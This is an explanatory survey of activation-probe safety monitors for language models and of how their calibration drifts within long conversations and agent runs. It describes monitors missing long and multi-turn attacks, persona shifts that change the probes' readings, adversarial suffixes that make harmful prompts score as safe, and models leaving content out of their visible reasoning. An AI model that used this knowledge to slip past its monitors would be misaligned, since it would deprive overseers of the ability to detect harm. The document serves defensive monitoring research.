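# Detecting Drift in Activation-Based Safety Monitors During a Single Long Episode

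## What an activation monitor is, and what it means for its calibration to fail

A large language model continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers who sell access to such a model want to know when a customer uses it to do harm. When the model works as an agent, running commands and editing files for someone, they also want to know when its own actions go wrong. They can have a second language model read everything the first one reads and writes, but this is expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a second model of similar ability can double the cost.

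An activation monitor, or activation probe, is a small classifier that takes numbers the language model has already computed, turns them into a safety score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the simplest kind of probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then got better detection by combining such probes with external classifiers. Google has deployed probes in Gemini, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

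Price is the older reason to look inside the model. A newer one is that overseers can learn less from the transcript than they used to. Current models often write out their reasoning before they act, and the usual arrangement is for one AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as the degree to which an observer can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that support monitorability were weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

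凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work, details two of those findings, both about visible reasoning. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute's report gives no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly forecasts, from the company's own experiments, that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. It names actions and activations as the other places to look.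 More will depend on activation monitors if they are to make up for what written reasoning no longer shows, though none of this is evidence that they work well.

### From text to a score

A language model first replaces each token with a vector of several thousand numbers, then passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the vector with information from earlier tokens and adds the result back in, so halfway up the stack the vector represents the token in the context of the tokens before it. This vector is called the activation, and $h_t$ denotes the activation at token $t$, taken at one chosen layer, usually near the middle.

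A linear probe multiplies each number in $h_t$ by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$s_t = w^\top h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(s_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_t}}.$$

The raw score $s_t$, called the logit, can be any number, and the function $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. To train the monitor, developers run labelled text through the language model, save the activations, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until harmful examples score high and safe ones score low. This training doesn't change the language model.

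This gives one score per token, but the decision is usually about a message or a whole conversation, so the token scores have to be combined. The rule for combining them matters a good deal. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens, and 990 of them score −3 while a run of ten in the middle scores +4.

The mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t$, is −2.93. The harmful passage barely affects it, and the effect shrinks as the conversation gets longer. The maximum, $\max_t s_t$, is +4, but a single outlier token in a harmless conversation could produce the same value, and a longer conversation has more tokens that might.

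Other rules look for a sustained rise. An exponential moving average updates a running value,

$$E_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}, \qquad E_0 = 0,$$

and the monitor takes the highest value that $E_t$ reaches. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the setting that Kramár and colleagues use, the ten-token run brings it to 3.99, and a lone freak token only to 0.5. A rolling mean over the last $K$ tokens,

$$R_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=t-K+1}^{t} s_i,$$

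is more cautious still. With $K = 10$ it reaches 4 at the end of the run, and a freak token lifts it no higher than −2.3. Attention probes go a step further and learn from data which tokens deserve the most weight in the average.

A recurrent probe keeps a memory. It carries a vector $m_t$ from token to token and computes the score from that vector instead of from the activation directly. In the minGRU, a deliberately simple recurrent network, the basic update is

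$$m_t = (1-g_t)\odot m_{t-1} + g_t \odot c_t, \qquad s_t = w^\top m_t + b,$$

where $c_t$ is new content computed from the current token, $g_t$ is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the same token, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. If $g_t$ were always equal to $\alpha$, this would be the exponential moving average again. Because the network learns when to make $g_t$ small, it can hold on to something for thousands of tokens, and a score late in a conversation can depend on what happened near its start.

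### A monitor built for deployment

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a working system with these parts, the Iris Cyber Probe, built at the company Reflection AI to catch people using its model Beam for cyberattacks. At every token in the user's messages and the model's output, a small neural network compresses the 5,120 numbers entering block 26 of Beam to 64 features. A minGRU uses those features to update its 128-number memory, which starts each conversation at zero, and a final logistic step gives the score. The probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters, compared with Beam's roughly 501 billion parameters.

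Many earlier probes were trained on one label per turn or per conversation, which makes it hard to tell a harmful request from the harmless refusal that follows it. Alfano and colleagues used finer labels. They had a language model split each conversation into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and judge every chunk by working through a fixed graph of policy questions. A chunk received a label only if all the reachable answers agreed. The rest stayed in the conversation as context but were not used for training or testing, so the published error rates exclude these ambiguous cases. The training set contained about a million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations, which had a median length of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of 221,000.

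The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in held-out conversations, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, detected 72.7%. Each monitor's threshold was set so that at most 5% of benign validation conversations raised an alarm. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on its own GPU reduced Beam's output by 0.6%. Running it on the same GPU as Beam reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

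The alarms were timed less accurately than the headline figure suggests. Of the 2,828 test conversations that contained harm, the monitor first raised an alarm during the first harmful chunk in 1,586, before it in 279, and after it in 795. It raised no alarm in the other 168.

### Thresholds and error rates

Let $S$ be the score of whatever unit the decision concerns, and $\tau$ the threshold. The two basic error rates are

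$$\text{FPR} = P(S > \tau \mid \text{safe}), \qquad \text{FNR} = P(S \le \tau \mid \text{harmful}).$$

The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that trigger an alarm, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that don't. Raising $\tau$ lowers the first and raises the second. A developer scores a set of safe examples, called the calibration data, and sets $\tau$ so that only an acceptable fraction of the scores exceed it. This value, called a locked threshold, stays fixed during deployment.

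The Iris probe has two thresholds, one for requests and one for model output, because safe requests and safe output have different score distributions. Alfano and colleagues first set each threshold separately, then moved both by the same amount until no more than 5% of benign validation conversations contained even one flagged chunk. They counted whole conversations because a single false flag can interrupt one. The chance that a safe episode sets off at least one alarm is called its any-alarm risk. On test data, the same thresholds flagged 5.44% of benign conversations but 10.83% of benign chunks. The chunk rate was higher because benign chunks inside harmful conversations set off alarms 21.0% of the time, against 0.80% in wholly benign conversations. When the researchers inspected the flagged chunks from harmful conversations, many appeared to contain harm that the labelling had missed.

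Papers on probes often also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Because the AUROC measures only ranking and involves no threshold, it is useful for comparing probes but can't reveal that a threshold is out of date. Suppose safe and harmful scores follow normal distributions centred on 0 and 3, each with standard deviation 1, and the developer fixes the threshold at 1.645. Now suppose every score shifts by the same amount.

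| Change in all scores | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4% | 36% | 0.983 |
| none | 5% | 9% | 0.983 |
| +1 | 26% | 0.9% | 0.983 |

If the monitor's scores shift down by one unit, it misses four times as much harm, but it appears to have improved because the false alarms nearly stop.

### Two things called calibration

Statisticians usually call a classifier calibrated when its scores can be read as probabilities, so that nine in ten cases that score 0.9 are harmful. For a monitor with a locked threshold, the calibration that matters is whether the threshold keeps producing the false-positive and false-negative rates it was set for. A monitor can have either kind of calibration without the other.

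Doubling every logit and the threshold makes the probabilities wrong but leaves every alarm unchanged. The probabilities also become wrong when harm becomes rarer. The Iris probe's training gave harmful and benign chunks equal weight, so an output of 0.9 means roughly a 90% chance of harm if half of all chunks are harmful. If one chunk in a thousand is harmful, the same output means a chance of about 1%. The error rates stay the same, because each is calculated over only safe cases or only harmful ones. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds on the raw logits, so they didn't need the probabilities to be right.

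Their results also show how easily calibration in the second sense fails. Overall, the locked thresholds came close to the target, flagging 5.44% of benign test conversations against an intended 5%. By origin, the rate was 2.48% for synthetic conversations, 6.93% for deployment data, 9.64% for one vendor's data and 19.30% for another's, though the last figure has a standard error of more than eight percentage points. On a separate collection of 3,217 benign coding sessions, it was 0.56%. The 5% rate described the mixture as a whole, but a user's conversation involves one kind of work, or begins as one kind and turns into another.

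That last possibility is within-episode drift. An episode is one conversation or agent run with a single growing context. Drift is a change during the episode in either the distribution of the monitor's scores or what a given score implies. Length alone may cause it, since Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs fail to generalize to long ones. Drift is benign if the monitor's error rates remain acceptable and harmful otherwise.

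### Two alarms

A drift detector tracks the monitor's scores and raises its own alarm when they no longer behave as they did at calibration. The monitor's alarm indicates that the content or behaviour is harmful. Either alarm can go off without the other, as an invented episode shows.

A coding agent takes 200 actions. Each action is one step and gets one score, and the monitor's locked threshold is 2. On the calibration data, ordinary work scored around −3 and harmful requests around 3. At action 40, the user asks for a script that copies saved passwords off a colleague's laptop. The score is 3.1, and the monitor alarms. The agent refuses, the user drops the matter, and the scores return to −3. The drift detector correctly does not alarm, because the request scored about the same as harmful requests did at calibration. From action 90, the agent reads a long series of machine-generated log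 files, and its scores settle around −6. The monitor correctly does not alarm, because the work is harmless. At action 105, the drift detector alarms because the calibration data contained nothing like fifteen scores in a row near −6.

The usefulness of that second alarm depends on whether the log files have also lowered the score a harmful action would get. If they have lowered all scores by 3, the password request would now get 0.1 and pass unnoticed, so the drift is harmful. If they have lowered only the scores of routine work, the request would still get 3.1, and the monitor works as well as before. The drift detector can't distinguish these cases because its only data come from harmless actions, which look the same in both.

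Catching harmful content and detecting that a monitor has stopped working are easy to confuse, because the same running statistics can be used for both. Most published tests on language models use these statistics to catch harmful content sooner, which is the monitor's own purpose. Success in those tests is little evidence that the statistics can reveal a failed monitor. For that task, the question is whether a drift alarm can fire soon enough, and with few enough false alarms, to be useful within one episode.

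## How a monitor's scores change meaning as an episode gets longer

A monitor's error rates can change during a long episode for at least three reasons. The rule that combines token scores can behave differently on a longer input, even if the scoring of each token stays the same. The direction that a probe reads can come to represent something different as the conversation proceeds. The language model can also move into a different persona or working state, which changes the activations that reach the probe. Researchers have studied these changes separately, and mostly without a safety probe, so the evidence for within-episode drift consists of several partial results.

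### Dilution and extra chances to alarm

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on much longer prompts. To make long benign prompts, they took ordinary coding requests, had Gemini recall the contents of related GitHub repositories, and added that code before or after the request until the prompt neared the model's limit of about a million tokens. These benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks the same way from harmful requests, which they placed at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They also tested synthetic multi-turn conversations that build from innocent security questions to an openly malicious request, along with similar conversations ("hard negatives") that never turn malicious.

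The researchers chose every threshold using short prompts only, so their results show how a threshold locked on short inputs performs on long ones.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short benign traffic flagged | Long benign traffic flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
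| Linear, exponential moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 9.84% |

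Dilution explains why the linear probe that averages over the whole prompt misses nearly every long attack. If $k$ harmful tokens score $a$ and the other $n-k$ tokens score $b$, the mean is

$$\bar{s} = b + \frac{k}{n}(a-b).$$

Suppose a monitor averages token scores and flags a prompt when the mean is above 0. If each token of a 200-token harmful request scores +4 and each token of the surrounding code scores −3, the mean is above 0 only while the whole prompt is shorter than 467 tokens. At 900,000 tokens the mean is −2.998, almost the same as for the code alone. An attention probe can give the harmful tokens more weight, but its weights must add up to 1 across the whole prompt, so hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens with tiny weights can still outweigh the 200 harmful ones.

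Taking the maximum causes the opposite failure, because every extra token is another chance of a freak high score. If each of $n$ harmless tokens independently had probability $p$ of exceeding the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1-(1-p)^n$. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies this formula to agents with several opportunities to set off an alarm in one task. A threshold that falsely flags 5% of 1,000-token inputs corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.00005. At that threshold, a harmless 900,000-token input would almost certainly raise a false alarm. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real false-alarm rate rises with length more slowly than the formula predicts.

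The peak of the exponential moving average behaves much like the maximum, because the last five tokens carry 97% of the weight when $\alpha = 0.5$. The probe that uses this peak caught nearly all the long attacks, but it flagged long benign prompts about 13 times as often as short ones. The probe that learns 20 separate token scores and adds up the highest value of each caught every long attack, but it also flagged most of the long benign prompts.

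All of this can happen without any change in the distribution of token scores. A drift detector that checks only token scores could correctly find no drift in them while a whole-episode average gradually becomes too insensitive to detect a new attack.

Length probably isn't the only reason the moving-average probe flagged 75.41% of the multi-turn hard negatives. The same probe flagged 16.78% of short benign questions about cybersecurity, so it was already prone to false positives on the subject, and a conversation about security gives it many chances to produce one. The 75.41% figure is also imprecise, because every rate in that column is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests a test set of only 61 conversations.

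Much of the damage from length is repairable. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.88% to 1.34%. It also made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for million-token prompts don't fit in the processors' memory. The windowed probe, which computes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and keeps the highest, did nearly as well after training on short prompts alone. Both probes still missed more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though their training data included multi-turn conversations. Dilution can't easily explain those misses, since the windowed probe looks at only ten tokens at a time.

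Monitors that read text can have the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of short attacks and 6.06% of long ones.

These figures compare separate datasets, not early and late positions in the same episode. Each long prompt arrived all at once, padded with code chosen for the purpose. The arithmetic of means and maxima also applies to a context that grows turn by turn, but the data don't show how quickly a monitor's error rates would change between, say, the fifth turn and the fiftieth.

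### A direction can reverse its meaning

A better aggregation rule can't help if the token scores stop meaning what they meant in training. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) observed this within single conversations. They studied how Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, represents whether an answer is true.

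They began with yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", balanced so that "yes" and "no" were right equally often. They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No" filled in as the model's own answer, and recorded the activation at the answer token. They fitted a regularized logistic regression on 90% of the questions to separate true answers from false ones, and kept the other 10% for testing. The result is a linear probe like those used for safety, but it detects factuality instead of harm.

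To follow the probe through a conversation, they inserted test questions at different points and computed a margin score. For each question $q_i$ in a set $Q$, let $a_i^+$ be the true answer, $a_i^-$ the false one, and $\phi(q,a)$ the logit the probe gives to answer $a$. Then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q_i \in Q}\left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

If the true answers score 2 and the false answers score −2, each question contributes 4. If those scores are swapped, each question contributes −4, and the probe now confidently classifies true answers as false and false answers as true.

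The first test used a short script in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model then gets two example questions wrong on purpose. In an empty context, the probe had separated true from false answers cleanly. The announcement weakened the separation, and the examples reversed it. A second probe, trained on questions about ethics, flipped in the same way. The model's behaviour also flipped, with its accuracy on general factual questions falling from 99.0% to 11.8%.

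One mundane explanation is that a probe trained in ordinary contexts may learn to detect the answer the context calls for instead of the true answer. Chat models learn to answer truthfully, so the two match in ordinary contexts, but they differ on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained new probes on questions from both the empty context and opposite day. They chose the layer where these probes worked best on held-out general questions, including questions asked after the conversations they were about to test, which gave the probes a good chance of staying accurate.

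They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. The first, from an earlier publication, was a discussion with a chatbot about its own consciousness. In the second, a chatbot starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The margin held up fairly well on general factual questions through both conversations. It turned negative on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", so false answers now scored as more factual than true ones. Likewise, the accuracy of the model's own answers was still 95.0% on general questions after either conversation, but it fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness and from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras.

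The reversal was similar when Gemma generated its own side of the consciousness conversation and when the script was replayed. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations flipped each time the speaker changed. After an added exchange in which the chatbot criticizes its earlier claims about chakras, the margin on that topic recovered substantially but didn't become positive again. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations, even a story about a language model becoming conscious. The reversals were somewhat weaker in Gemma 3 12B than in the 27B model, and the 4B model hardly changed. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered the consciousness questions too poorly at the outset to be tested further.

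Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, in which the model represents as factual whatever suits its role. If they are right, the probe may still be tracking something real, but no longer what its developer intended. Moving the threshold would correct a uniform shift in the scores, but not a reversal. After a reversal, false answers score higher than true ones, the AUROC drops below 0.5, and any threshold does worse than chance.

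Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the margin unchanged, because the constant cancels in each difference, but such a shift makes a locked threshold inaccurate. Separate plots of the true and false answers show that, after the conversation about consciousness, the two kinds of answer had swapped positions and both had also moved somewhat towards "non-factual".

Scoring a few standard test questions at intervals during an episode may not reveal that a monitor has drifted. In these results, the probe's scores on general questions looked normal when it was failing on the topic under discussion, so useful test questions would have to concern that topic.

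Lampinen and colleagues studied only a handful of conversations, and they chose dramatic ones. They measured factuality at an answer token instead of harm across a message, and they tested no deployed safety monitor. A probe for cyberattack requests may be more stable, since a request for malware is still a request for malware whatever role the model is playing. The study shows that a direction can reverse within one context, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens to safety probes.

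Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested something closer to the ordinary practice of training a probe on single messages and then using it in conversations. Their probes detect whether a model has enough information to answer a question. They trained the probes on standalone questions and applied them to 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one requirement at a time. In three of the four models tested, the probes' AUROC at middle and late layers was between 0.20 and 0.55, so many of them ranked sufficient and insufficient cases in the wrong order more often than not. The probes typically classified the information as sufficient a turn or two too early. Training new probes on the conversations raised the AUROC to about 0.93. The direction separating the two classes in conversations was 57 to 81 degrees from the space spanned by the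 single-message directions.

That recovery is less impressive than it looks because later turns were, by design, more likely to contain enough information, and a turn's relative position alone gave an AUROC of 0.934. When Kamiński and colleagues compared only states from the same turn number, the retrained probes scored 0.76 to 0.86, and a classifier that only counted words in the user's messages did about as well. A safety probe trained on escalating attacks could likewise learn to score turns as suspicious because they come late.

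A probe can fail even when the activations still contain the information it was trained to detect. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's output was correct, then tested them on new datasets. One of the better probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.63 on short answers when trained on the same dataset, but 0.26 when trained on a single different dataset for the same task, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. Linear probes trained and tested within each dataset could still do well, so the activations still contained the signal, but it was related to correctness in a different way. If the same thing happens within an episode, retraining could fix a monitor that recalibration can't. However, the study compares datasets and doesn't follow the signal through a conversation.

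*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) studies attacks that escalate over several turns. It reports that a model's representation of a harmful reply moves closer to that of benign text when the preceding conversation is included. An activation probe may therefore score the same reply differently with and without that conversation, while a classifier that reads only the reply would score it the same both times.

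Activations change somewhat with position even without role-play or an attack. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent features needed to describe them, rises steadily with position in a text, and that the correlations between activations also change. A drift detector built on the assumption that activations late in an episode are distributed like those near the start could therefore raise an alarm over ordinary text, whether or not the monitor's error rates have changed.

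### The persona behind the activations

In the experiments on factuality, a conversation led the model into a role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of movement directly. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from editor and consultant to ghost and jester, and answer a common set of 240 questions. They averaged the activations for each character and for the model behaving as its usual self. The "assistant axis" is the usual average minus the average over all the characters that the model fully adopted. Projecting an activation onto this axis measures how closely the model resembles its trained assistant persona at that moment.

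They then had other language models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models drifted only slightly in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from the assistant end of the axis in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held for all three tested models and all three simulated users.

The model's position on the axis seems to depend more on the latest user message than on a gradual build-up over earlier turns. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A long conversation can stay off-centre because the user keeps sending the same kind of message, and a change of subject may bring the model back.

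A model's persona matters for safety because it is related to what the model will agree to do. In a separate test on Qwen 3 32B, the researchers followed each of 2,750 role-playing openings with 440 harmful questions. The model's position after the opening correlated moderately with how often it then gave a harmful answer ($r$ between 0.39 and 0.52). It rarely gave harmful answers near the assistant end. Further away, the outcome depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more harmful. Anthropic describes simulated conversations with worse outcomes, including one in which Qwen encouraged a user's growing delusions as its activations moved away from the assistant end.

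None of these experiments measured whether the shift disturbs a safety probe. Simple algebra shows when it would. Let $v$ be a unit vector along the assistant axis, and suppose a conversation moves the activation by $\delta$ along it, from $h$ to $h + \delta v$. A linear probe with weights $w$ then gives

$$w^\top(h+\delta v) + b = s + \delta\, w^\top v,$$

where $s$ is the original score. If the probe's direction is perpendicular to the axis, $w^\top v = 0$ and nothing changes. Otherwise, every score moves by the same amount, and the locked threshold is wrong. The overlap for any deployed probe is unknown. It could be substantial, since the directions that distinguish personas account for 19% to 34% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat data.

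The conversations in that study have at most 15 turns, while a coding agent may work for thousands of steps. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real coding-agent sessions contributed by 29 people. The longest session in their comparison of models has 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. Questioning the agent during a session would change the rest of it, so they copied the context at a chosen point, asked the question in the copy and then discarded the copy. This leaves the original session unchanged, so the researchers can measure it at as many points as they like.

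The 25 questions concern the model itself, such as which programming language it likes best. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 means that it fully fits the usual assistant manner. As a control, the researchers ask the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. At agent step $t$, they define the drift gap over a set of questions $P$ as

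$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\bar{J}^{\,\text{filler}}_{t,p} - \bar{J}^{\,\text{real}}_{t,p}\right],$$

where $\bar{J}$ is the average grade. A positive gap means that the real session moved the model away from its usual manner by more than the filler did. After the filler, for example, one model replied that it had no preferences. After the real session it chose Python.

Of the 23 models tested on the longest session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30 on the five coding questions. Among models measured at all 12 positions, the average gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of +1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none. Neither a model's developer nor its use of extended reasoning predicted the size of the gap.

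Across the full collection of sessions, the gap was already present at the first measured position and declined slightly afterwards. Compaction, in which the software replaces earlier history with a summary to free up space, made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 over 169 events. A shuffled version of a session, or an unrelated session, shifted the model about as much as the original did. These results suggest that being in the middle of agentic work produces most of the effect, and that the number of steps adds little. A drift detector that uses the start of the episode as its reference sample may therefore treat an already shifted state as normal.

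The size of the average effect depends on the grader. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 over the 57 sessions was +0.165, but graders from five model families disagreed even about its sign, and a combined score from the Sonnet and GPT graders couldn't be distinguished from zero. The graders agreed more about which models drift most. Counts of features such as hedging phrases and stated preferences, which don't require a grader, also show the change in style on the longest session. In the comparison of 23 models, every model received a transcript that Claude had written, so part of the gap may come from imitating Claude.

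Ding and colleagues measured behaviour, not activations. When they tried to reproduce the shift by steering a model's activations along one candidate direction, the behavioural score didn't change as expected. A model that readily names a favourite programming language hasn't necessarily become more dangerous, and a probe for cyberattacks may respond to it as before. The study shows that a model's state can change early in a long session and stay changed, but not that such a change makes a safety monitor less well calibrated.

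Refusal rates can change too, and less consistently. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found opposite changes in two older models as the context grew to 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano went from refusing about 5% of harmful requests to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast went from about 80% to about 10%. A monitor that reads Grok 4 Fast's output would therefore process far more harmful text late in a session, and might raise more alarms for that reason alone, even if its calibration hadn't changed. A drift detector that tracked the frequency of alarms would have to distinguish that case from a monitor that had started to misfire.

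### Error rates by position

No published study appears to plot a safety probe's error rate against position within one episode. Kramár and colleagues placed attacks at different points in their long prompts, but their main results combine the placements into a single miss rate. The closest work on an activation probe is by Kamiński and colleagues, who report separate results for turns 2, 3 and 4. However, their probe does not target harm, and they report AUROCs, not error rates at a fixed threshold.

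*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven language models as text-reading monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. In the one condition where length mattered, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points of accuracy as the transcripts grew, while the other five held steady or improved by up to 9 points. The average over all seven declined smoothly, so it does not describe any of the models well. Accuracy on short transcripts did not predict which monitors would fail on longer ones.

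Similar differences appear in model routing, where software decides which language model should answer each message. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) compares two predictors of answer quality, both trained only on conversations of two to four turns. The predictor that rereads the whole history each time had a mean squared error of 0.086 on conversations of that length and 0.183 on those with eight turns or more. The error of the predictor with a recurrent memory rose from 0.092 to 0.098. This is mildly encouraging for recurrent safety probes, although predicting answer quality is a different task and eight turns is short for an agent.

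The snapshot method would make the missing measurement fairly easy. An experimenter could copy a real session at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, then add the same harmful request to one copy from each point and the same harmless request to another. Comparing the scores with the locked threshold over many sessions would give a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each position. Repeating the test with filler of equal length in place of the session would separate the effect of length from that of content. Harmful and harmless requests would need to appear equally often at every position, because otherwise a probe that had only learned to associate late turns with harm would look accurate.

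## What a drift detector watches, and why steps in one episode are not independent

An experimenter can measure a monitor's error rates at any point in an episode by inserting requests already known to be harmful or harmless. In a live episode, a drift detector usually has only a series of unlabelled numbers, so it is hard to know what a drift alarm means. Neighbouring numbers in the series also tend to be similar, so the detector needs more steps to raise a trustworthy alarm than it would if the steps were independent.

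### One flag rate, several explanations

Take a coding agent whose monitor scores each action. Let $p$ be the share of actions that are harmful, $a$ the monitor's flag rate on benign actions, and $b$ its flag rate on harmful ones. The overall flag rate is

$$f = (1-p)\,a + p\,b.$$

| Situation | $p$ | $a$ | $b$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at calibration, no harm | 0% | 1% | 80% | 1% |
| More harmful actions | 5.1% | 1% | 80% | 5% |
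| More false alarms | 0% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Some of each | 2.5% | 3.1% | 80% | 5% |
| Harm that the monitor no longer detects | 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A rise in flags from 1% to 5% could come from any of the middle three rows. If the agent has turned to harmful work, the monitor is working and somebody should stop the agent. If $a$ has risen, the agent may be doing nothing wrong and the threshold needs attention. In the last row, the flag rate is the same as at calibration, but the monitor has become useless because it flags harmful actions no more often than benign ones.

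Looking at the whole distribution of scores doesn't remove the ambiguity. If benign scores have the distribution $F_0$, harmful scores have the distribution $F_1$, and a fraction $p$ of the scores are harmful, the detector observes only the mixture $(1-p)F_0 + pF_1$. An analyst can often estimate $p$ from the mixture's shape by assuming that $F_0$ and $F_1$ haven't changed since calibration. But that assumes the monitor hasn't drifted, which is what the detector is supposed to check.

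This problem affects models in general. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of tests for changes in data, points out that without further assumptions, a change can damage a model's performance to any degree, and that nobody can compute the new error rate without labels. To learn the most from a few labels, it suggests training a classifier to separate old data from new, then having someone label the examples the classifier most confidently identifies as new. In an agent run, that would mean sending the most unfamiliar steps to a human or a stronger model for labeling. With enough true labels, even delayed ones, a detector can track the error rate itself, as *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) does.

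*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests drift detectors on the scores of four text classifiers. In the main benchmark, a stream of benign prompts switches to mostly harmful ones. A working classifier's scores should change at that point, and Leong says explicitly that the benchmark measures how well the detectors catch a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

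A smaller test covers the opposite case. Leong took 22 harmful prompts with computer-optimized suffixes that had made a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier score them as safe. The 18 prompts whose suffixes fit within the software's length limit scored about 0.01, like ordinary safe prompts. A low score no longer meant that a prompt was safe, but the distribution of scores had hardly moved. Because the drift detector compares scores, it missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The runs reuse the same 22 prompts, so they aren't independent tests.

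The factuality inversions described earlier could go undetected in the same way. If a probe scores equal numbers of true and false answers, and the two groups exactly swap scores, the pooled distribution stays the same.

### Four possible inputs

The monitor's own scores are the easiest input to use because they already exist. They can show that scores have moved relative to the locked threshold, which bears directly on false alarms, but not why they moved. As in the log-file example, scores from harmless steps also don't show how the monitor would score harm. To catch dilution, the detector should track whatever number the threshold applies to as well as the token scores.

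Activations contain much more information than a score. A common measure of how unusual an activation is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

$$d_t^2 = (h_t-\mu)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(h_t-\mu),$$

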